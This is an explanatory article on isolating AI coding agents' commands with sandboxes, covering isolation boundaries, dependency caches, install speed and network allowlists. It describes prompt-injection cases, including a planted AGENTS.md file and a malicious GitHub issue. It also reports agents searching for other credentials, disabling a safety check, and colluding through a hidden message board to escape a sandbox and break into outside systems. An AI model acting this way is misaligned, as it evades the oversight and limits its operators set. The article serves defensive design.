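# Running AI agents' commands in sandboxes: isolation, dependency caches and install speed

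## What happens when an agent runs a command, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Programmers use agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to write, repair and test software. Agents do much of this work through ordinary shell commands, the kind a person would type into a terminal, and many of those commands download and run code that strangers wrote. Operators therefore often put agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a running program can read, write, contact and consume. These limits slow the work, because a new sandbox with no network connection lacks the third-party packages that most software needs and has to get them again for every task. Shared caches, prebuilt images and saved copies of a working sandbox reduce the delay, but each opens a channel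 between sandboxes or to the outside.

### From a request to a process

Suppose a programmer with a JavaScript project types "run the tests". The request goes first to the harness, the program that runs the commands the model requests and returns their output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex's harness puts the request into a longer text with standing instructions, the name of the current folder and a list of tools the model may call. One of these tools is a shell, which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model can only produce text, so it writes a structured request to call the shell with `npm test`, the usual command for starting a JavaScript project's tests. OpenAI's *Local shell* documentation describes the same division of work for developers who build their own harness, where the model sends the command and the developer's code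 executes it.

The harness then starts a process on the machine. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, the process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each request against the permissions of the account that the process runs under. Without a sandbox, that is normally the programmer's own account, and the kernel applies the same permissions whether a model or a person chose the command. `npm test` can therefore read whatever the programmer can read, including other projects and the keys for logging in to other machines.

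Suppose the tests stop immediately because a package is missing. The harness adds the error message to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which then outputs the command `npm install`. npm is a package manager, a tool that finds, downloads and installs dependencies, the outside packages a project uses. It contacts the registry, the server that hosts the packages, works out which further packages each one needs, and writes them all to disk. A project can have hundreds or thousands of dependencies, according to *Typing one install command has run strangers' code on developer machines* (Rojas, 2026), and for more than fifteen years npm also checked each one for an install script, which is code in the package that runs on the machine during installation.

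Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm skips dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them, according to the security company Socket. The project's own scripts still run, as the blogger Stéphane Robert points out. In this example, the new default only delays third-party code, because the tests then load the installed packages and run their code with the same permissions.

The model requests `npm test` again, the tests pass, and it sends a final message to the programmer, who never mentioned installing anything. Bloom Security, a security vendor, has tried to estimate how often agents install packages. Its telemetry from dozens of organisations suggests that they install about 70 a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting those packages' own dependencies, and that usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer. Help Net Security's *npm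 Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports the estimate. Bloom benefits if the problem looks large, but even a tenth of the developer figure would be more than one unreviewed package on most working days.

### Four sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions someone planted in what it reads, or the model is misaligned and has a goal of its own. A sandbox designer also needs to consider malicious packages, which can do damage even when the agent does nothing wrong. The designer can treat overeagerness and misalignment as one category, because in both cases the agent pursues its task, or some other goal, by means its operator did not want.

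An agent can do damage by mistake, without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to repair some software using copies of the files and to leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up, its deletion followed the junctions. In under two minutes it removed about 55,550 files, 48,218 of them from the live project, and destroyed the history that Git, the version-control system, could have used to restore them. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. On shared machines, an agent can also delete a colleague's work. Anthropic's internal incident log describes an agent that was told to cancel "my job", picked the job on the cluster with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

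In a prompt injection, an outsider gets an agent to follow their instructions by putting them in text the agent reads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* documentation gives an example. A user asks Codex to fix a bug described in a GitHub issue. The description, which anyone could have written, asks the reader to run a one-line script and report the output. Each step looks like normal debugging, but the script sends the project's latest commit to a stranger's server.

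Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a more elaborate version found on a real machine in 2026. The security firm Forever Security discovered a file called AGENTS.md, the conventional name for a project's instructions to coding agents, on a customer's computer. It looked like 13 kilobytes of ordinary engineering guidelines, but it included an instruction to install a malicious npm package. When the firm's researchers opened Codex in the file's folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The changed settings applied to every later Codex session on the computer, in any project. The researchers then wrote a different file for Claude Code, asking it to route its traffic through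 a supposed company gateway. Claude Code complied about half the time, which gave the researchers the user's login token. Attackers who use this method are usually after credentials and source code.

Attackers can easily combine prompt injection with package installation. *Clinejection*, by the researcher who publishes as adnanthekhan, showed that the title of a GitHub issue could get an agent at Cline, which makes a coding tool, to run `npm install` on an attacker's package. The attacker could then use a shared cache to reach the company's release credentials.

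An agent can run the correct command and still cause harm if the package it installs is malicious. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) describes a malicious release of the npm software kit for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. The kit averages about 12,000 downloads a week. Researchers detected the release on 8 October 2026, about 11 minutes after it was published. Its install script collected npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI tools. It also tried to republish itself through any npm account whose credentials it found, which put the victims' own users at risk. The attack did not breach Tensorlake's sandboxes, but they could not protect developers, who install the kit on their own workstations and build servers, outside any sandbox. npm 12's default settings would have skipped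 the install script, but not malicious code in the kit itself.

The fourth source of harm is an agent working around obstacles to finish its task, which can look like diligence. Another agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error mid-task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it might use. Another retried a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the same tendency on a far larger scale. OpenAI was training and testing models in sandboxes that had no internet access but could install software through Artifactory, a package service it hosts internally. On 12 May 2026, an agent left a note there asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. Over the following weeks, such notes grew into a message board where agents that were meant to work separately traded discoveries. They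 also found a way to make Artifactory, which had internet access for fetching packages, send requests to other sites on their behalf. In July, during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, agents used these routes, along with exposed credentials and further security flaws, to break into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

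No human had directed any of this. The agents were mostly trying to score well on an evaluation of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Files, credentials, other people's work and outside systems were all at risk, and the agents' traffic knocked out the package service on 4 July.

Some months before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. The two companies' reports are compatible if the OpenAI agents were overzealous about an assigned goal. Whether they were overzealous or pursuing their own goals hardly matters for the sandbox. A mistaken command finds a gap in the limits only by accident, but an agent stuck on an impossible task may search for one for days and pass it on to others.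 Operators who run capable agents on hard problems have to build the sandbox for that case.

### Why people cannot approve every command

The simplest safeguard is for the harness to show each command to a person and wait for approval. Claude Code long worked this way by default, reading files freely but asking before it changed them or ran most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the problem with this approach as approval fatigue, in which users who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve.

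Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are capable of objecting. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt, partway through a coding session, showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were probably more careless than they would be on their own projects, since they had nothing to lose, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic alternative. Even so, permission prompts are a poor safeguard for agents that people use because they can work for hours,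 since users become less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the session goes on.

Users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given standing permission for some shell commands. Most of these permissions covered all commands that run a particular programming language, such as any command starting with `python`, which in practice permits everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks completely bypassed.

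Closer attention would not solve the problem, because a command's text reveals little about its effects. `npm install` looks the same before and after a package is compromised. Software that inspects commands has a similar limit. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, once a command has started another program, the harness can no longer see or control what that program does. NVIDIA's security team therefore recommends setting limits in the operating system, where they cover every process however it started. Anthropic's automatic alternative, a second model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but it still relies on judging commands in advance.

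In a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access, an agent can run commands without permission, and the harness prompts the user only when a command needs something beyond those limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, and switching off every check would also reduce prompts without making the agent safer. Fewer prompts may well help indirectly if people look harder at the ones that remain, which is plausible given the testers' decline over a long session. How much a sandbox protects depends on where its limits lie and how well the isolation boundary, the mechanism that enforces them, holds up against the programs inside.

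### Why isolation and fast installs conflict

Isolation is simplest when a sandbox starts empty, has no network connection and is deleted after the task. An empty sandbox contains no credentials to steal and nothing left behind by an earlier attacker. Without a network, stolen data cannot leave the sandbox. Deleting the sandbox removes anything a bad command changed in it. NVIDIA's team also recommends managing the sandbox's lifecycle so that code and secrets do not accumulate there.

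When an agent runs tests in such a sandbox, the package is always missing because no earlier install has survived, and `npm install` fails because the sandbox can't reach the registry. Allowing a connection to the registry gets the install working, but each new sandbox downloads and unpacks the same files again. Installs are fastest when packages are already on disk from someone else's install, in a shared store that every sandbox can read and add to, and sandboxes can reach the registry for anything the store lacks. But because every sandbox can add to the store, one can leave an altered package there for the next one to run.

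Operators look for a compromise between full internet access and none. In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts install dependencies with full internet access, and then the agent runs with the internet off by default. This works well for packages that the programmer can list beforehand, but not for one that the agent discovers it needs halfway through the task. Any hostile code in the dependencies can also use the internet connection during setup.

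OpenAI's internal package service, Artifactory, was also a compromise, a single opening in an otherwise closed sandbox. The agents got through it using two features that installing a package does not strictly require. They could leave data in the service for other sandboxes to find, and make the service contact addresses they chose. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and wiped the message board the agents had made there, they started a new one by writing messages in directory names.

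## Choosing the isolation boundary

Anyone building a sandbox has to choose an isolation boundary and decide how much of the agent's activity to put behind it. The common boundaries are a process sandbox, a container, a user-space kernel and a microVM. They differ most in how much of the host's kernel sandboxed code can reach, which matters because a flaw in the kernel can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

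If an agent runs `npm test` without a sandbox, a malicious package can open files outside the workspace, the project folder that the agent works in. One such file is `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a private key for logging in to other machines.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs a command on the programmer's existing system, while the kernel restricts what the command and every process it starts can do. Codex and Claude Code both use one when they run on a programmer's own computer. On Linux they rely on bubblewrap, an open-source tool that starts programs inside new namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one resource, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network.

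Before the command starts, bubblewrap builds a new file tree from folders on the real disk and makes each one writable or read-only. When the package tries to open the private key, the host's kernel looks up the path in that tree. If bubblewrap left out the home folder, the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist. If bubblewrap included the folder as read-only, the package can read the key but can't change it.

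According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write only to the working folder but can read nearly the whole computer, including `~/.ssh` and the file that holds Amazon cloud credentials. Unless the user adds those locations to a list of denied paths, only the limits on network access stop a malicious package from sending a stolen key to an attacker.

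Linux sandboxes can also use a system-call filter, a set of rules that the kernel applies to each system call. The filter can refuse a whole type of call, but it receives a file name only as a memory address, so it can't allow one file and refuse another. Claude Code's optional filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Without it, a command might get a program outside the sandbox to act on its behalf. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two ways Codex can restrict network access. It can put a command in a network namespace with no connections, or use the filter to block direct network calls so that traffic has to go through a proxy. Where bubblewrap is unavailable, Codex falls back on Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts a process's access to files without creating namespaces.

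On macOS, both products use Apple's built-in Seatbelt framework, according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. With Seatbelt, the kernel checks each operation against a list of rules when the program attempts it, rather than building a separate file tree. The kernel follows any links before checking a path, so a link in the workspace to `~/.ssh` gives no extra access.

Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox runtime, which blocks changes to Git hooks, the scripts that Git runs automatically when someone commits code. On macOS, the block covers repositories that the agent creates during the session. Anthropic warns that on Linux the runtime lists the files to protect only at launch, so it doesn't protect hooks in any repository the agent clones later.

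Bubblewrap doesn't need administrator rights, because Linux can let an ordinary account create a user namespace and, within it, the other kinds of namespace. Ubuntu has blocked this by default since version 24.04, so an administrator has to add an exception first. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Windows has no direct equivalent of bubblewrap or Seatbelt, so OpenAI built its own sandbox there. Claude Code's sandbox runs on Windows only through the Linux subsystem.

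A process sandbox shares the host's kernel, installed programs and any files the rules allow. A package that exploits a kernel flaw through a permitted system call can bypass all the rules. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a process sandbox for agents and explicitly excludes kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model.

### Containers

A container also consists of ordinary processes in their own namespaces, but its files come from an image, which is a packaged set of files, usually a small Linux system plus whatever tools its author added. Docker, the best-known container software, places an empty writable layer on top of the image's read-only layers, and OverlayFS, a part of the Linux kernel, merges them into one file tree.

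When the package tries to read the private key, the host's kernel can't find it in the merged tree, because the image never contained the programmer's home folder. The package could read the key only if someone had mounted that folder, or attached it to the container's file tree. Operators normally mount the workspace so that the agent's edits reach the real project. If the package changes a file from the image, the kernel first copies that file to the writable layer, and the change disappears when the operator deletes the container.

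Containers still send their system calls to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug that affects one container therefore affects them all, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) states that a single such vulnerability is enough to escape a container.

An agent can crash a shared kernel without attacking it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. One agent searched every file on its system for some text. The search reached a special file supplied by the kernel and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container that shares the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which puts another boundary between them and the physical server.

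### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and implements Linux's system calls itself. When the package tries to open the private key, gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry looks for the path among the container's files and reports that it doesn't exist. If the package asks for a file that the container does have, the Sentry opens it or gets a helper process called the Gofer to do so.

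The Sentry still depends on the host's kernel, but it uses a narrower set of system calls than an ordinary container can make. To attack the host's kernel, the package would normally have to take control of the Sentry and then find a kernel flaw that those calls can reach.

Because the Sentry reimplements Linux, some programs behave differently inside it. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding test cases both in ordinary containers and under gVisor. In ordinary containers, 86.78% passed. Under gVisor, 85.18% passed at first, and 86.91% passed after the engineers fixed the problems they found. Many of the cases fail in any environment, so gVisor's small final lead is probably noise.

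gVisor also has compatibility gaps that the average doesn't show. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, all 89 passed in ordinary containers and 87 passed under gVisor. One bug made tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, use almost a full processor core when it should have been idle. Other tests failed only because gVisor changed the timing of events. These results come from gVisor's own blog and don't measure speed, but running each task both ways is a good test of compatibility.

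Tencent preferred gVisor to microVMs partly because gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while its engineers say microVMs need physical servers. That can be reason enough to choose gVisor if an operator's cloud provider doesn't support running virtual machines inside other virtual machines.

### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. Amazon's Lambda service and several commercial agent sandboxes use Firecracker, the best-known software for running microVMs. When the package in the example asks for the private key, the guest kernel looks on the microVM's virtual disk, which doesn't contain it. If the package asks for a file that is on that disk, the guest kernel works out which blocks it needs. Firecracker, which runs as a process on the host, then reads those blocks from the file that stores the disk, so the host's kernel handles the blocks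 but never receives the path the package asked for.

The microVM shares the host's physical hardware and virtualization software. An attacker who controls the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in that software to escape to the host, for example in the code Firecracker uses to emulate a disk or network card. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, which leaves less to attack. Kata Containers gives containers this kind of boundary by running each one, or each small group, in a lightweight virtual machine.

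Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, treats microVMs as stronger than containers but doesn't rank Seatbelt against them. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces Seatbelt's rules, so Prasakis argues that the comparison depends on which attacks the operator expects. Maintenance also matters. Vaughan (2026) reports on a security comparison in which one microVM product had not updated its virtual machine software for at least 471 days. The self-hosted version of E2B, an agent sandbox built on Firecracker, had gone 399 days without an update. A microVM that lacks a year of security fixes may protect the host less well than an up-to-date gVisor.

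By October 2026, advanced AI agents had escaped a sandbox in the OpenAI incident that Prasakis cites, so operators cannot assume that any single boundary will hold against the strongest models.

### Start time and memory

Wang and Zheng give approximate start times for all four boundaries but measured only Docker and their own Sandlock, on a six-core AMD machine with 8 GB of memory. Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, timed Docker startup on a two-processor virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud and on an M1 Pro Mac. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured the memory used by its agents' containers on a server with 2 TB. Firecracker's widely quoted memory figure of under 5 MB, which Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) repeats, is several years old.

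| Boundary | Start time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | About 30 ms (Wang and Zheng) | Little beyond what the command uses |
| Docker container | About 300 ms (Wang and Zheng); 554–568 ms in the cloud with a solid-state disk (Khan) | About 50 MB idle and 200 MB at peak (*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*) |
| gVisor | About 200 ms (Wang and Zheng) | The container's memory plus the Sentry's |
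| Firecracker microVM | About 100 ms (Wang and Zheng); low hundreds of milliseconds (*Tracekit Box*) | Under 5 MB for Firecracker, plus the guest kernel, programs and cached files |

A stronger isolation boundary doesn't have to start more slowly. Firecracker boots a kernel in less time than Docker takes to start a container, because most of Docker's delay comes from work other than creating the boundary. Khan found that creating the namespaces took about 8 ms of a start-up of more than 550 ms. Once Docker had downloaded an image, its size made almost no difference to start-up time on a solid-state disk. The type of storage and the computer mattered much more, as the same small container took 1,157 ms to start with a conventional hard disk and 1,528 ms on a Mac, where Docker runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine.

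These delays matter most when each command gets a new sandbox. Wang and Zheng estimate that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At Khan's cloud speeds, starting 30 containers would add about 17 seconds of waiting, compared with less than a second for 30 bubblewrap sandboxes. *SpecBox* (2026) also identifies start-up delays that accumulate over successive tool calls as a major problem for interactive agents. If the operator keeps one container open for the whole session, the start-up delay occurs only once.

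Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on a server. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine, according to Huang and colleagues. Its machines have about 1.6 TB of memory on average, or roughly 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. These figures may overstate the extra memory that microVMs need, because DeepSeek uses them for security tasks and for agents that operate a graphical desktop, which could need more memory in any sandbox.

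Some of the difference comes from the microVMs. When a program inside one reads a file, the guest and host kernels may each keep a copy in memory. The guest kernel also keeps memory the program has finished with, unless the operator has set up a way to return it to the host. DeepSeek's engineers tested remedies for both problems. Sharing one copy of the files in common read-only layers among microVMs cut peak memory use by 40.2%, although peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Clearing out old cached files and returning free memory to the host made little difference to the peak but cut total memory use over time by 21.2%.

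Agents make this waste worse because they spend much of their time waiting for the model. *TideSand* (2026) shows that they use the processor in short bursts but occupy memory between them. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that coding agents' peak memory use was 15.4 times their average. A virtual machine large enough for the peak therefore leaves most of its memory unused on average, and other sandboxes can't use the spare memory unless the machine returns it to the host.

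MicroVMs keep one busy workload from slowing the others on the same host. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a program that repeatedly requested memory, then added seven competing programs, one every ten minutes. Ordinary containers slowed down as they competed for the same parts of the host's kernel. gVisor was slower from the start and slowed further under load. The Firecracker microVM was slow just after starting, while it claimed its memory from the host, and then ran at a steady speed.

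### The cost of handling many small files

Installing packages can create thousands of small files, and each one takes several system calls to open, write and close. A small delay on every call can add more time than a slow sandbox startup.

Bubblewrap should add little overhead here, since it sets up the file tree in advance and the host's kernel then handles each system call directly. Sandboxes that inspect calls as they happen can add more. The kernel enforces Sandlock's usual file rules, but Sandlock's default option for making changes reversible sends file operations through a separate supervising process.

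Evidence is mixed on whether file operations are faster in a container's own writable layer or in a volume, a storage area that Docker mounts from outside that layer. On a hard disk, Khan created 500 files in 173 ms in the writable layer and 834 ms in a volume. But for a 256 MB file on a solid-state disk, the volume was faster, with a typical speed of 194 MB per second against 1.1 MB per second in the writable layer. Khan attributes this to OverlayFS copying a file before changing it, but that should happen only to files already in the image. On the Mac there was no significant difference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which promotes a rival file system, also found that OverlayFS slowed reads and writes of a large file compared with an ordinary Linux disk. Operators can find out which location is faster for them by timing one of their own installs in both before choosing.

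gVisor has the clearest reason to be slow with small files, because calls have to pass through the Sentry. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that calculations run at normal speed while programs that make many system calls suffer most. Its measurements come from old machines and from gVisor's slowest way of intercepting calls, so they say little about current performance.

The developers have since removed part of this overhead. gVisor's *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (2023) reports that letting the Sentry open files directly, without asking the Gofer each time, more than doubled the speed of looking up a file's details, but made gVisor depend more on Linux's own file protections. gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) describes an extra layer that speeds up changes to the container's own files. gVisor now turns both on by default. At the time of those tests, the extra layer did not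 cover mounted folders such as the workspace, where a project's packages usually go. An install might therefore run faster if the operator keeps the packages inside the container's own file tree.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a more recent paper, reports that running healthcare agents under gVisor made reading files in sequence about 20–40% slower and added 2–5 ms to opening a network connection. The paper calls this acceptable because the agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. That reasoning doesn't apply to coding agents that install packages and run tests. *AgentCgroup* found that work by the operating system, rather than the model, took 55–60% of coding agents' time. Reading files in sequence is also easier than creating thousands of them, so installs could slow down more.

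The performance lost to gVisor depends heavily on the workload. In a post published by gVisor (2021), the Chinese company Ant wrote that once its engineers had worked specifically on the bottlenecks, 70% of its production applications lost less than 1% of their performance. That result is a poor guide to package installs, which are a different workload.

In a microVM, the guest kernel can create and look up files on its own disk without contacting the host for each one. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* reports that a complete container build of a large blog took 1 minute 29 seconds in Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product, and 1 minute 45 seconds outside it. The paper attributes the difference to chance. The tests ran on a Mac, where Docker already puts ordinary containers in a virtual machine, so they compared two virtual machines and can't show how much a virtual machine slows a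 build.

Unpacking the same files in every sandbox can take more time than the isolation boundary adds. In a DeepSeek test that replayed recorded agent commands, the whole job took 79 minutes when each sandbox unpacked its project and tools from a compressed archive, and 45 minutes when the sandboxes mounted the same files as a ready-made read-only layer.

### One command or the whole session

An operator can place the isolation boundary around each shell command or around the agent's whole session. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands and the processes they start, while the harness runs outside it with the programmer's normal permissions.

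Three other parts of Claude Code also run outside the sandbox. Its built-in file tools read and edit files without a shell command. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as after an edit. Tool servers, which use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), are separate programs that give the agent extra abilities, such as searching a database. If the user has set the sandbox to hide `~/.ssh`, a malicious package that `npm test` loads can't read the key stored there, but the same package could read it if a tool server loaded it.

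Code inside the sandbox may also be able to make other code run outside it later. NVIDIA's security team warns that hooks and the commands that start tool servers often run without a sandbox. An agent that can edit the files defining them can add a command that runs with full permissions the next time the harness starts. The team therefore considers it mandatory to block changes to these files, even if the user approves them, and recommends running the whole development environment in the sandbox, including hooks and tool servers.

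Claude Code lets the model request to rerun a command outside the sandbox when the sandbox caused the command to fail. The request goes through the normal permission rules, which brings back the approval prompts that people tend to accept. An administrator can turn this option off.

Anthropic considers the per-command sandbox insufficient for unattended work, so its documentation describes several ways to isolate the whole session. The sandbox runtime, still a preview, applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire Claude Code process. Users can also run Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine. All of these options apply the same limits to file tools, hooks and tool servers as to shell commands.

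A larger enclosure creates a different problem because it also contains the harness, and commands may be able to use the harness's access. Claude Code needs a connection to the model's servers, a way to log in and permission to write to its settings folder. Anthropic warns that a session with access to certain settings files can add a hook or tool server that runs outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code normally. The runtime protects some of these files by default, but the user must protect the rest.

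Users can combine the two approaches by running Claude Code in a container and keeping its per-command sandbox on. The container limits the whole session, and the inner sandbox keeps shell commands away from the harness's settings. In a container without special privileges, though, the inner sandbox works only in a weaker mode.

Another option is to keep the harness outside and run all of the agent's commands and file operations in one sandbox that lasts for the session. DeepSeek's earlier training system worked this way. Commands can't access the harness's credentials, and packages the agent installs remain available for later commands. DeepSeek later moved the harness into a sandbox as well, to avoid losing work when training jobs stopped rather than for security.

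A sandbox that lasts for a whole session shouldn't be reused for another user. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because anything one user leaves behind can affect the next. It suggests keeping a pool of sandboxes ready so that users don't have to wait.

### Process sandboxes or microVMs on a programmer's computer

The main argument for a process sandbox on a programmer's own computer is that it fits the existing workflow. Wang and Zheng point out that developers often lack administrator rights and that their agents run many commands lasting a fraction of a second. A process sandbox uses the tools already on the computer, so there is no image to build or update. In their tests, the process sandbox Sandlock added about 5 ms to each command, and Python, Node and common build tools ran unmodified once given access to the temporary folders they needed.

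Sandlock can also tighten the rules partway through, for example by allowing network access during an install and removing it when the tests begin. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock, but the paper recommends a microVM instead for services where users who may attack one another share a machine.

Docker argues that a programmer's own agent needs a microVM too. *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) objects that process sandboxes cover only the agent, not the environment it works in. The agent keeps needing things from the host, such as new packages, and each one may trigger another permission prompt. It also objects that these sandboxes work differently on each operating system. Docker's own sandbox first ran agents in containers and moved to microVMs in 2026.

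Docker's case for microVMs is strongest for agents that use Docker themselves. Many projects run their database or tests in containers, which require the Docker daemon, a background program that creates and manages them. If an operator gives a sandboxed agent access to the host's daemon, the agent can use it to start a container with the host's files mounted. Running a second daemon inside an ordinary container usually requires privileges that weaken that container's isolation. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) describes the company's solution, which gives each microVM its own kernel and daemon. The agent can then have full administrator rights inside the microVM without controlling containers on the host.

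Docker wrote its own virtual machine software because Firecracker runs only on Linux, while many developers use macOS or Windows. The article claims that the resulting virtual machines start so fast that there is no trade-off left, but it gives no start time. Docker has a commercial interest in this claim, since it offers Sandboxes free to individual developers and is looking for business customers for the enterprise version.

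*The Untrusted Autonomous Workload*, also on Docker's website, is more open about the drawbacks. Each sandbox keeps its own downloaded images, so sandboxes often store duplicate files, and deleting a sandbox deletes its images. Start-up time adds up for anyone who creates dozens of sandboxes a minute. The author also lost half an hour to a build step that failed because the microVM handled memory in larger blocks than one dependency expected. These drawbacks are minor in a session that lasts hours but hard to justify for a single command.

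Prasakis compared Docker Sandboxes with four other microVM tools on 23 features that affect ease of use, such as sharing files and keeping installed packages. Docker Sandboxes and Prasakis's own SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The tests checked only whether a feature existed, not how well the boundaries resist attack.

In a survey by Prasakis, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents were using a sandbox, even though most respondents were engineers and a third worked in security. Docker argues that developers will skip a sandbox if it is slow, but speed does not seem to be the main reason these respondents went without one, since 60% of those without a sandbox said they had never considered it. The sample was small and came largely from Prasakis's own contacts, but the results suggest that a built-in process sandbox, switched on by default, would protect more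 people than a stronger one they have to install.

A company can choose a different boundary for each product. Anthropic uses gVisor for its Claude.ai website, Seatbelt and bubblewrap for Claude Code, and a full virtual machine for Cowork, another agent product (Willison, 2026).

A microVM on a programmer's computer still has one large opening, the workspace folder, which Docker Sandboxes shares with the host so that the programmer and the agent can work on the same files. An agent can add a Git hook there, or a script in the project's `package.json` file, and the programmer may later run either one outside the sandbox without noticing. Git doesn't include hooks in a project's diff, so a normal code review misses changes to them. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* recommends checking the hooks and scripts after each session and having the agent work on a separate branch.

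## Deciding what the sandbox may contact and which credentials it holds

Any sandbox that allows outgoing connections can leak data the agent can read, as Anthropic warns in its documentation. A microVM with an open internet connection keeps a malicious package away from the host's kernel, but the package can still upload the project's source code to any server. The operator therefore has to decide which destinations the sandbox can reach and which keys and tokens to put inside it. The choice of destinations also determines whether `npm install` works.

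### Why file limits and network limits need each other

To steal `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a malicious package has to read the key and send it somewhere. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs limits on both file and network access, because an attacker can get around either limit alone.

If the sandbox limits only file access, the package can send out everything it is allowed to read. That always includes the source code in the workspace, because the agent has to read the code to work on it. Only a network limit can stop the package from sending it out.

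If the sandbox limits only network access, the package can change files that other programs use. For example, it could add a line to the script that runs whenever the programmer opens a terminal. When the programmer next opens one, the line runs outside the sandbox with their normal internet connection.

Network limits also restrict what comes in. An agent without web access can't open a web page that contains planted instructions or download a program the page recommends. It can still encounter such instructions in the project's own files or in a package's documentation, so cutting off the network makes prompt injection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

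### How a filtering proxy works

Operators usually limit network access with an allowlist, a list of the only destinations a sandbox may contact. A filtering proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox, checks each connection against the list. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's local sandbox have no direct route to the internet and can reach only the proxy, through a Unix domain socket.

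Suppose the agent runs `npm install` in such a sandbox. Environment variables configure npm to use the proxy, so npm sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. If that name is on the allowlist, the proxy connects to the registry and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it blocks the connection or prompts the user to allow the new domain.

A malicious package can ignore the environment variables and try to contact its own server directly. The attempt fails because the proxy is the only route out of the sandbox, and the package can't edit the allowlist because the proxy runs outside the sandbox. Some legitimate programs also fail to connect. For example, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* reports that Bun, a JavaScript tool that also installs packages, has trouble fetching them through the proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions.

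Getting the allowlist right can take several attempts. Python's package index, for example, is at `pypi.org`, but the packages are at `files.pythonhosted.org`, so an allowlist with only the first address lets pip find a package but not download it. The allowlist rules are particularly strict for the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for developers who use its API. Each list can hold up to 100 exact host names and no wildcards, and if a server redirects a download to another host, that host needs its own entry. For Codex, OpenAI offers a ready-made list of 71 domains that developers commonly need to install and build software.

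### What a domain check misses

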